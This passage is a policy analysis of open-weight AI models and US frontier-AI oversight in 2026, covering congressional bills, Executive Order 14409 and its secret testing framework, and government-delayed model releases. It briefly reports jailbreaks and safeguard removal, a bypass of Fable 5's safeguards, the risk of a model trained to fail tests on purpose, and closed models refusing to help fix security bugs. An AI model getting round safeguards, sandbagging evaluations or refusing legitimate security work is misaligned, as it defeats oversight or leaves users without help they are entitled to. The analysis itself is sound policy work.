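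The evidence was preliminary, as Dahlgren acknowledged. It came from two private roundtables, interviews with government and industry experts, and a table of test scores that developers had mostly reported themselves. The roundtables included officials and academics, but also investors and AI and defence companies with money at stake. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor, helped pay for the work. Dahlgren asked the Pentagon to collect the missing figures on where it used open models and how they affected its costs. The brief identifies plausible benefits, but their size is unknown without those figures.

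Some of Dahlgren's assumptions are out of date. In Dahlgren's table, Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 87.3 on a general test of knowledge, against 88.7 for the best closed models, so a ministry could choose an open American model and lose little capability. By December 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, and Amazon's Ergo was far behind the best closed models on very long tasks. That gap may not matter for searching documents, but it would matter for a system that plans and carries out long operations. Dahlgren also relied on exercises in which AI gave teams planning biological attacks no clear advantage, but the models in those exercises were much weaker than today's.

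Other developments have strengthened the case. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that Dahlgren worried would restrict open models. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also gave officials a real example of trouble with a supplier. The ministry now has more American open models to choose from than in 2024, but they are a weaker substitute for the best closed ones.

### What outsiders can learn from the weights

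Supporters often point to the success of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change. It runs much of the internet, and Dahlgren notes that it also runs on warships and missile-warning satellites. A programmer who finds a flaw in the Linux operating system can locate the faulty lines, write a correction and offer it to the people who maintain the code. Supporters argue that with enough people looking, most flaws will be found.

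*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) explains why outsiders have more trouble checking and improving models than open-source software. Nobody can reliably recover the training data from a model's weights, much as nobody can work out exactly how a cake was made by examining it. If a model uses the word "delve" too often, outsiders might guess that it learned the habit from Nigerian English, but they can't check without the training data. For the same reason, they can't easily offer the developer a correction or take the project in a new direction with a different design.

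In *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), Nobel and colleagues divide an AI system into eight parts, of which the weights are only one. They imagine a driverless car that hits a woman in a wheelchair at night. Investigators would want the training data, to see whether the model had learned from enough similar scenes, and the car's logs, to see whether it detected her at all. Published weights would help them test how the model makes decisions, but would not give them the data or the logs.

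Outsiders who have a model's weights can test it as often as they like without the developer's permission, and they can be sure that nobody has changed it between tests. Nobel and colleagues accept that having many people look for weaknesses helps here much as it does in software. The security company Semgrep has argued that weights cannot be inspected, which leaves buyers unable to audit what they use. The security blog flyingpenguin disagreed in *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, arguing that buyers need proof of where a model came from, a training process that others can repeat, and a way to detect tampering. That answer is good in principle, but most "open" models come without their training data, so outsiders cannot repeat the process.

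Open models are also harder to fix than open-source software, though the difference is smaller than critics sometimes suggest. A Linux user can ignore a security update, just as someone with an old copy of a model can ignore a new version. But a software fix may change only a few lines, which users can apply to their own copies. Fixing a model usually requires new weights, so a company that has retrained the old ones must do that work again. There is also no practical way to warn every user of a model about a flaw. In 2024, Nobel and colleagues put the cost of removing a model's safeguards at under $200.

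### If the world builds on Chinese models

Dahlgren asked in 2024 whether Chinese open models would take over if American ones were missing from the market. The House committee's figures on American use suggest that, to a large extent, they have. Supporters of open weights argue that many users want cheap models they can run themselves. If American companies don't offer good ones, these users will choose Chinese models and build their software and skills around them. Supporters say American restrictions would speed this up, while Chinese models would remain available online.

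David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, made a similar argument about safeguards in July, saying there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He mentioned 15 critical security bugs that Kimi K3 had fixed after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to help. Sherman's account of the Hugging Face break-in fits this pattern, since the American company used a Chinese model to defend itself against an attack by an American one.

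The evidence that people use Chinese models is much better than the evidence that using them causes harm. Neither Beijing nor Washington can switch off a downloaded model, and a user who runs it on a private machine sends no data to China. The remaining risks are hidden behaviour that tests miss and dependence on Chinese developers for the next version. These are good reasons for a defence ministry to avoid such models, but weaker reasons for an ordinary business such as a bakery.

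The argument also supports having good American open models, but not releasing every American model. Nobel and colleagues point out that adversaries can use open models to save years of work and billions of dollars. A model that would help Chinese hackers is just as dangerous to publish if its developer is American. Amodei set out a different priority in Anthropic's reply to the letter on 27 July. He worries most about an authoritarian government building models more powerful than America's, whether or not those models are open. The most dangerous might be one that China trains in secret for its army and security services. His main remedy is to keep advanced chips out of China. Greater use of American open models would do nothing about a secret Chinese model.

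### Who profits, and what supporters answer

Many of the signatories would make money from the policy they recommend. According to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*, the likely beneficiaries besides Nvidia include Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which build or distribute open models. Giving a model away can also be a commercial tactic. Nobel and colleagues describe Meta's release of its Llama models as an attempt to make the model a cheap commodity, which would hurt rivals such as OpenAI that charge for access.

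Supporters answer that their opponents have interests too. Sacks accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Amodei denies this and says Anthropic has never asked for a ban on open weights. OpenAI's signature on the letter isn't clearly against its own interest, because OpenAI also publishes some models and the letter doesn't ask it to publish its best ones. Dahlgren and Corrigan are more credible sources, since they work for research institutes and don't sell models, and their claims are more cautious than the letter's.

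Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights can increase competition and give customers more control. He rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The alliance replies that people misuse closed models as well, and that keeping weights secret won't stop a determined attacker. Its members add that safety depends on the whole system around a model, including who may use it, what it may do and what records it keeps. This argument is persuasive for a bank or a hospital that wants to be safe, but an attacker who runs a downloaded model can leave those controls out.

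The letter is weakest on timing. Its signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", yet they concede that developers can't control weights after release. If officials wait for a demonstrated harm, they won't be able to recall the model that caused it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which favours openness where people can manage the risks, warns that it can undermine safety if nobody is able to monitor, evaluate and respond to misuse. Amodei wants mandatory pre-release tests that would also apply to sufficiently capable open models. The alliance also calls for "rigorous evaluation", but it doesn't say in its launch statement whether a bad result should stop a developer from publishing the weights.

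## Two alternatives: rules by capability, and public AI

Anthropic and the Open Secure AI Alliance disagree about open weights, but both want powerful models evaluated. That suggests a government could set rules according to what each model can do, instead of deciding how many developers there should be or whether they may publish weights. Other reformers want the state to own some of the computers and models, so that it depends less on companies of any kind.

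### Anthropic's position of July 2026

Dario Amodei made the best-known case for rules by capability in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July. American officials were reportedly considering a ban on companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and Amodei opposed it. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because users pay only for the computing needed to run them. He also thought a ban would not stop people planning a cyberattack or a biological attack, since they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

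He proposed three measures instead:

- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, would go through mandatory tests before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.
- The United States would not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and would crack down on smuggling.
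- The government would act against industrial-scale distillation.

The controls on chips and distillation matter because American law can't make Moonshot or Alibaba have their models tested. Amodei argues that China can't build models more powerful than America's without American chips. Distillation partly gets around the chip shortage because it needs much less computing than training from scratch, and he thinks it can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American ones.

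Amodei shares the worry that nobody can recall published weights, but he wants open models tested to see whether they are more dangerous, rather than concluding that they should fail. He mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer.

### The charge of self-interest

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that companies selling closed models stand to benefit when open ones get more scrutiny, which is why Sacks and other critics distrusted Anthropic's motives. Amodei conceded that a ban on Chinese models would protect American companies from competition, but wrote that this had never been his goal.

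His proposal partly supports that answer. Mandatory tests would apply to Anthropic too, and the exemption would spare most of the open ecosystem. But the open models still subject to testing would be those good enough to take customers from Claude, and controls on chips and distillation would slow Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic on price. The policy would serve both Anthropic's business and its stated security goals, so the July statement can't show which mattered more.

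Anthropic's requests to Congress are better evidence. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the main bill then before the House and wrote that it arguably made dangerous models legally harder to stop. Hashim favours strong regulation and might have been an ally of Anthropic. The company then said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

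On 30 November Amodei published a tougher outline. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists its main parts, including risk assessments before training, independent tests, government authority to block unsafe models, and outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to the companies. Anthropic's next draft bill will be a better guide than this outline to what the company will accept.

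### One test for a model that keeps changing

Suppose Congress adopted Amodei's testing rule, and a closed model and an open one of equal ability both failed. The closed model's developer could add filters to its service and try again, or offer the model only to approved customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. The open model's developer would have to retrain it or keep it private, because users can leave out any filters that come with the download.

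The difference is larger when both models pass but the testers have missed something. Let m be the chance that a test misses a dangerous ability, h the harm that people do with the ability each month, and T the number of months before someone puts a stop to it. The expected harm is then:

m × h × T

Suppose a closed developer needs one month to notice and repair the problem, so T is 1, and copies of the open model stay useful to attackers for two years, so T is 24. A test that misses one dangerous closed model in 10 would then allow as much expected harm as a test that misses one dangerous open model in 240. The same pass mark can therefore leave very different amounts of risk. The numbers here are invented, and T would be shorter if defenders quickly repaired the systems the model could attack. The added harm would be close to zero if people could already download an equally capable model.

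Testers also have to decide which version of an open model to test. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* addresses the objection that safety controls on open models are pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. It argues that any good reason for supervising closed models also applies to open ones.

Testers can deal with part of the objection by acting as an attacker would. They can remove the model's refusals, retrain it on hacking or biology, connect it to other software and then measure what it can do. This is a much harder test than a closed model faces with its safeguards in place, and an open developer could reasonably complain about unequal treatment. But if the government tested both models only as delivered, it would be counting safeguards that users can delete from the open one. Even the harder test covers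 only methods that the testers know, and users can keep improving their copies for years.

A developer could also open a model in stages. Thinking Machines Lab, a company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has proposed starting with a monitored service and ending with a full release of the weights. SmarterX reports that the company would widen access only when the evidence supported it. This would give the developer some time to fix the model before it lost control of the weights. But the earlier stages wouldn't show what people might do by retraining the weights, and a foreign rival could publish a similar model in the meantime.

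Failing a model also has drawbacks, so it matters where the bar is set. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* accepts that open weights are harder to evaluate but denies that this makes them comparable to a chemical, biological or nuclear threat. Someone making such a weapon also needs practical expertise, a laboratory and materials, and has to get past the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. This is a fair argument against failing an open model merely because it gives good answers about biology. It applies less to hacking, where an attacker may need little more than a computer.

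The United States also couldn't stop a foreign developer such as Moonshot from releasing a model that failed American tests. It could do little more than forbid Americans to use the model, which Amodei considers useless. He accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons risks out of self-interest. Until it does, Amazon and Nvidia would face tests that their main open-weight competitors could ignore.

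### Antitrust protection in exchange for open models

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative research institute in New York, has proposed a bargain that would keep a few closed companies at the frontier but give other developers regular access to their work. The leading laboratories want to cooperate against theft and distillation, and they have asked Congress for a safe harbour that would protect them from antitrust liability when they do. Under the institute's proposal, *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a laboratory that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once those versions had passed independent risk evaluations.

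The schedule is important because developers can't plan around one-off American open releases. Regular releases would also keep prices down, since any company with servers could host the models and compete for customers.

The institute also argues that Chinese models are less secure. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Openness doesn't explain the whole gap. In the same evaluation, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking, in which an outsider takes over an AI agent, at least as well as every DeepSeek model.

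The institute admits that few models would suit the bargain. A suitable model must be good enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and different enough from the company's best product to protect its intellectual property. Because Kimi K3.1 Pro is so close behind the best public closed models, an American laboratory would have to give away a fairly recent model. But the Chinese releases make the safety condition easier to meet, because publishing an American model adds little danger if people can already download one with the same abilities. The American model could still win customers by being harder to hijack or by having a reliable successor.

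The schedule could put pressure on the evaluators. If a model failed just before its release date, the government would have to excuse the delay or take away the laboratory's antitrust protection, and passing the model would be easier than either. The bargain would also fail if Congress gave the laboratories that protection without conditions, because they would have little reason to publish anything in return. The Congressional Record contains an amendment to the 2027 defence bill, from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, on collaboration against "adversarial threats and AI security risks", and its definitions begin with the antitrust laws.

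An earlier, less demanding proposal, *Position* (2025), would require frontier laboratories to release small "analog" models to improve public oversight without holding back innovation. Small models would be safer to publish, but they probably wouldn't draw many users away from Kimi or Qwen.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026 there were three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who would test the models and in how much a developer would have to prove before release (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

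The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, is the most explicit about small developers. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The tiers below come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version.

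| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; register; have an audit every year |
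| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Give a licensed private assessor continuing access to judge its safeguards |

Most start-ups and universities would have no duties. Even a company that had spent $3 billion would stay in the lowest tier if its revenue was below $50 million.

The thresholds are based on computing and money, which are only rough guides to what a model can do. Under a rule based purely on capability, however, someone would have to test a model to find out whether it is exempt from testing. Counting operations is easier and lets most developers know where they stand. But distillation can produce a strong model with much less computing, so a dangerous model might stay under the limit. The bill would let officials raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary lists no power to lower them if training became more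 efficient.

The summary doesn't mention open weights, and some of the duties fit them badly. Large developers would need a plan for preventing theft of their weights, which makes little sense for a model that anyone can download. The Commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days, but the suspension wouldn't affect copies already on other people's machines. The bill also counts the original training run together with any later "substantial modification", so a small company that adapted a very large open model might become a frontier developer, depending on how officials defined "substantial".

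The bill's definition of catastrophic risk raises another problem. When a model helps someone make a weapon, the definition counts only help that is "not otherwise publicly available". Once one developer has published a model that gives such help, a later model with the same ability might fall outside that part of the definition. This is sensible if the aim is to measure added danger, but a single careless release could weaken the rule for every other developer.

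Trahan revised the bill in November. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on catastrophic risk, while the new one would keep stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards.

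Schiff's MONITOR Act is a licensing law. An independent organisation would check an advanced model, and the developer would need approval before releasing it. In September, Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require independent monitors for all companies. His announcement of the bill, carried by Targeted News Service, focuses more narrowly on the "most advanced" and most dangerous development. Approval would be the only real point of control over an open model, because its developer could not withdraw it after release. Officials would therefore probably want stronger proof from an open developer than from a company that could still withdraw its model. A small company would also find the process harder to afford than Google would.

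The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet federal standards and put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Inspection could work well for Anthropic or OpenAI, which have offices and staff to inspect, but much less well for a loose group of volunteers in several countries. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. An open developer might be sued over a copy it has never seen, so its liability would depend heavily on when responsibility passed to the person who modified the model.

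Hashim and colleagues think SAFE is the strongest bill but criticise its timing, because the Commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once while most other measures would wait 18 months. The bill's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, promised "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

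None of the bills has an easy route into law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses from January, with 56 seats in the Senate. They would normally need 60 votes there to end debate on a bill, and then the president's signature. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry and has encouraged companies to police themselves.

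### The case for public AI

Under all three bills, companies would build the models and officials would check them. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 paper by Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, argues that the government should build some models as well. Sitaraman is a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Pascal worked at the White House for seven years. They were responding to Sam Altman and others who argued that America must rely on its leading companies to stay ahead of China. They call this a policy of "unregulated national champions", meaning companies free of rules on market power but still subject to ordinary law.

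They describe AI as a supply chain with four layers: hardware, cloud computing, data and models, and applications. A few companies dominate the lower layers, so a government that buys a finished application also depends on the companies in the layers below. They propose that the state build data centres, organise public data, train models on public machines and hire its own experts. They would also have it regulate private AI companies somewhat as it regulates public utilities, to encourage competition and prevent abuses of power. In electricity or railways, such rules often require a company to serve customers on fair terms or bar it from neighbouring businesses.

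Sitaraman and Pascal don't address whether models should be open or closed, and public AI is compatible with both. Its main security benefit is that a ministry with its own computers and engineers could keep essential systems running if a supplier withdrew a model. Sitaraman and Pascal also argue that in-house experts would be better at judging what private companies sell. They blame years of contracting out for high fees, weak government capacity and failures such as the launch of the Affordable Care Act website.

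Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a much more drastic version of the regulatory half. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. This might reduce dependence on Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which now sell both. But the framework doesn't define an "AI company", so even a tiny open developer with a harmless model might need a charter. Amodei's exemption for weaker models would cover that developer.

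Cost is the obvious objection to public AI. The FRONTIER Act's top tier starts at $10 billion of spending over three years, which suggests how much a government would need to spend to compete with the leading companies. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that only a few companies can afford large-scale cloud infrastructure, and they treat this as a reason for public investment. The National AI Research Resource, the existing federal programme that gives researchers access to computing, is still a pilot and can support few projects. A public data centre would also have to buy its chips in a market that Sitaraman and Pascal describe as close to a monopoly, so the state would still depend on a chip supplier.

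Speed may be a bigger problem. A government laboratory a year behind the leading companies would be training models worse than the ones it could download for free. The state would do better to run good American open-weight models on its own machines and adapt them to public work. This would cost far less and give officials control over daily use, although they would still rely on companies to release the next version.

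The government would also have to recruit people whom AI companies want to hire. Sitaraman and Pascal expect that staff who believe in public service would cost less than consultants. That may be true, but it would be harder to compete with the AI companies, which can offer much higher pay and more computing power.

Testing needs some of the same experts, but far fewer. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess. Congress has provided little even for this smaller task. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the July bill for giving large responsibilities to an office that it hardly sets up.

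## How the United States supervises the leading closed developers

None of the three bills is law, so American officials supervise the leading AI companies through existing powers and through requests that the companies usually accept. The table lists the main instruments from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | Legal force | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreement with CAISI | Companies sign by choice | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May |
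| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary, on terms the White House keeps private | OpenAI submitted its Astra model |
| Request to limit a release | No public legal order behind it | GPT-5.6 reached the general public 13 days after its first approved users |
| Export-control directive | Binding at once | Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July |

### Promises, reports and tests

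In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that outside experts would help test their models before release and that they would protect unreleased weights. The promises included no penalties for breaking them. That October, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to require companies training the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

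President Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) write in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that his administration considered the reporting rule too burdensome. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal research institute, says the Biden order contained only two main kinds of regulation and thinks both were small compared with what Trump's officials have built since.

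The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in effect after the order ended. They gave CAISI's parent agency access to major new models before and after release. But the Congressional Research Service notes that they made no provision for telling the public about the tests, and they left out several frontier developers. The agreements of May 2026 covered more of them. The public may now learn even less about the tests, because a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) refers to reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If so, outsiders would no longer see evaluations like CAISI's 2025 comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones.

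Officials began to want more than tests after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. By early May the White House had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its first plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. The White House cyber office was also working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Trump called off a first signing ceremony because he didn't want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He signed an order on 2 June.

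### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Much of the order concerns defence. Section 2 directs agencies to secure their own networks and offers hospitals, banks and utilities help that can include covered frontier models "where appropriate". Section 3 deals with the models themselves. Its clauses are discussed in turn below, using the Federal Register text.

Section 3(a) gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides which models cross that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials share the results with developers "as appropriate", so a developer isn't guaranteed to learn its model's score.

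The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside the order's definition. The choice of the NSA to make the decision is also unusual. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian standards body, which would normally publish its criteria and invite comments. The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any other part of the government, which is a good reason to involve it. But Ropes & Gray also notes that foreign developers may be unwilling to give their models to an American spy agency.

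Section 3(b) called for a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building will count as covered. The developer can also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The second part counts 30 days back from the model's release to the first trusted partners, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The clause doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model to themselves. If a company gives officials a model on 1 March, its partners could receive it on 31 March, and everyone else might wait until April or August without any breach of the order.

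Officials have access to the company's most valuable unreleased product during that first month, so the order makes that access subject to rules on confidentiality, insider threats and intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models would attract attackers.

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Commerce could therefore use its export powers against Anthropic ten days later without breaking the order. Section 5 also denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a company couldn't sue officials for ignoring the disclaimer.

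The order leaves several practical matters open:

- It gives no definition of a covered frontier model, beyond saying who will decide.
- It has no criteria for trusted partners and no way to settle a disagreement about them.
- It provides no new money. When the Congressional Research Service examined the order in July, the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the new clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.
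- It has no rule for a case in which officials find a danger and the developer wants to release the model anyway.

The last gap matters most because, if officials can do nothing at the end of the 30 days except fix their own systems, the order gives them little beyond early warning. That warning is useful, and it is all that some officials wanted in May. But a developer still has to consider how officials might use their other powers if it ignored their concerns.

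### The August framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework had met the deadline, but officials wouldn't say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day White House staff went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Officials planned to give the details only to participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

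People at such meetings are the source of what the public knows. They told Axios, in *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), that a covered frontier model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose risks to national security. Unlike the order, this definition leaves out open-weight models and adds a moving standard, since the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". A model could lose that status because a rival overtook it, yet remain just as useful to a hacker.

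The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), summarizing Axios' reporting, adds that companies must host a model in a secure environment and limit their own employees' use of it during the 30-day review. If this is accurate, the review hinders a developer's own work as well as delaying its launch, because AI companies use their newest models to write code and do research.

In Semafor's *View*, the publication's technology editor defends the secrecy. The editor argues that the science of testing AI is so young that officials have little worth hiding yet, and that the review mainly gives the government a head start, partly for its own hacking operations, which it would want to keep private in any case. Secrecy also makes sense for the test questions, because a developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on purpose. But these reasons don't justify secrecy about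 the terms of participation, the list of companies or how officials choose partners.

Secrecy could also weaken the framework by discouraging companies from joining. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* describes industry worries that companies outside the briefing won't volunteer because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. In Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that rules meant to protect the public can't work if only technology companies have read them.

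CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the result of a review or reveal that one took place. Sam Altman chose to disclose that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and called the process "productive". Customers considering another company's model cannot tell whether it passed the review, had problems that the developer fixed, or was never submitted.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed requests for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that the framework is unclassified, as a White House official had acknowledged, and asks only for its text, terms, participants and selection process. The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*,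 found almost all of the useful content blacked out, apart from the names of a few officials involved. The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but by early November the Office of the National Cyber Director was still refusing to release key documents (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

### Gold Eagle and the choice of partners

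The order also called for a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with companies that volunteer, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

AI tools can find flaws faster than programmers can fix them, and several teams may report the same one. Under the order, the clearinghouse first coordinates the search so that teams don't duplicate work. Its staff then check that reported flaws are real, decide which are most urgent and help distribute the repairs. A limited release allows time for these repairs.

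It is unclear whether Gold Eagle has the resources for that job. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes it as using the government's "existing authorities and resources". Companies also want protection from lawsuits before they share information about flaws. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides this, but its protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. A senior official admitted at the launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The Senate passed an extension in August, but it would have lasted only until 11 December.

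*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said the Gold Eagle clearinghouse would also give the White House control over which companies could use new models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of its Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those of its programme, Daybreak. A White House official replied that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

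A single anonymous source is weak evidence of how Gold Eagle works. The broader claim is more plausible, because the order explicitly gives officials a role in choosing trusted partners. But sharing flaws and choosing partners are separate tasks in the order. If one body did both, companies that wanted early access would have a reason to report their flaws promptly, which would help defenders. They would also have a reason to stay on good terms with the officials who ran it.

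Early access to a model has commercial as well as security value. A software company that receives a model a month before its competitors can fix its products and build new ones before they do. Ropes & Gray warns that the framework could create a privileged tier of companies. The administration has also reportedly planned to name more than two dozen firms "national champions", compared with the five developers that have CAISI agreements. The importance of the title would depend on whether it brought early access, contracts or only prestige.

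### The request to OpenAI

Neither the framework nor Gold Eagle existed when OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6. According to The Information, Altman told staff on 24 June that agreeing to the government's request for a limited preview was the quickest way to a wide release.

OpenAI's limited preview began on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI proposed customers, officials gave feedback on them, and more were due to join the following week. OpenAI wrote that it had shown officials its plans and the model's abilities beforehand, and that it was limiting the launch "at their request". Altman wrote on social media that the company had planned an open launch, and he called the change "bad news".

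OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 had not reached the company's highest danger level for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI added that such tests can't cover every way people might combine a model with other tools. Officials may have had better tests, or they may have wanted time to prepare. They have not published their reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay was proportionate.

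CAISI carried out more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI announced a public launch late on 7 July, and it took place on 9 July. A source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI the go-ahead (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

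The public therefore waited 13 days. That is a short delay for most customers, though Axios quoted OpenAI's complaint that it also kept the best tools from people defending computer systems. Any safety benefit depends on what the first users did with the model, and neither OpenAI nor the government has published how many flaws those users repaired.

### The order to Anthropic

Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the government had used a much stronger instrument. Accounts of the episode disagree on dates. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq, for example, places the release of Mythos 5 in April, apparently confusing it with the earlier Mythos model. The following dates come from Anthropic's own statements and the Commerce Department's letters:

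- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.
- **12 June, 5:21 pm Washington time:** Anthropic receives the directive and withdraws both models.
- **26 June:** Commerce allows Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). Fable 5 stays off.
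- **30 June:** Commerce lifts the controls on both models.
- **1 July:** Anthropic restores Fable 5 for users worldwide. Its access to Mythos 5 remains limited to approved organisations.

The directive came after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company later tested weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that they could do what Fable 5 had done in the report. It concluded that the weakness gave attackers no special advantage.

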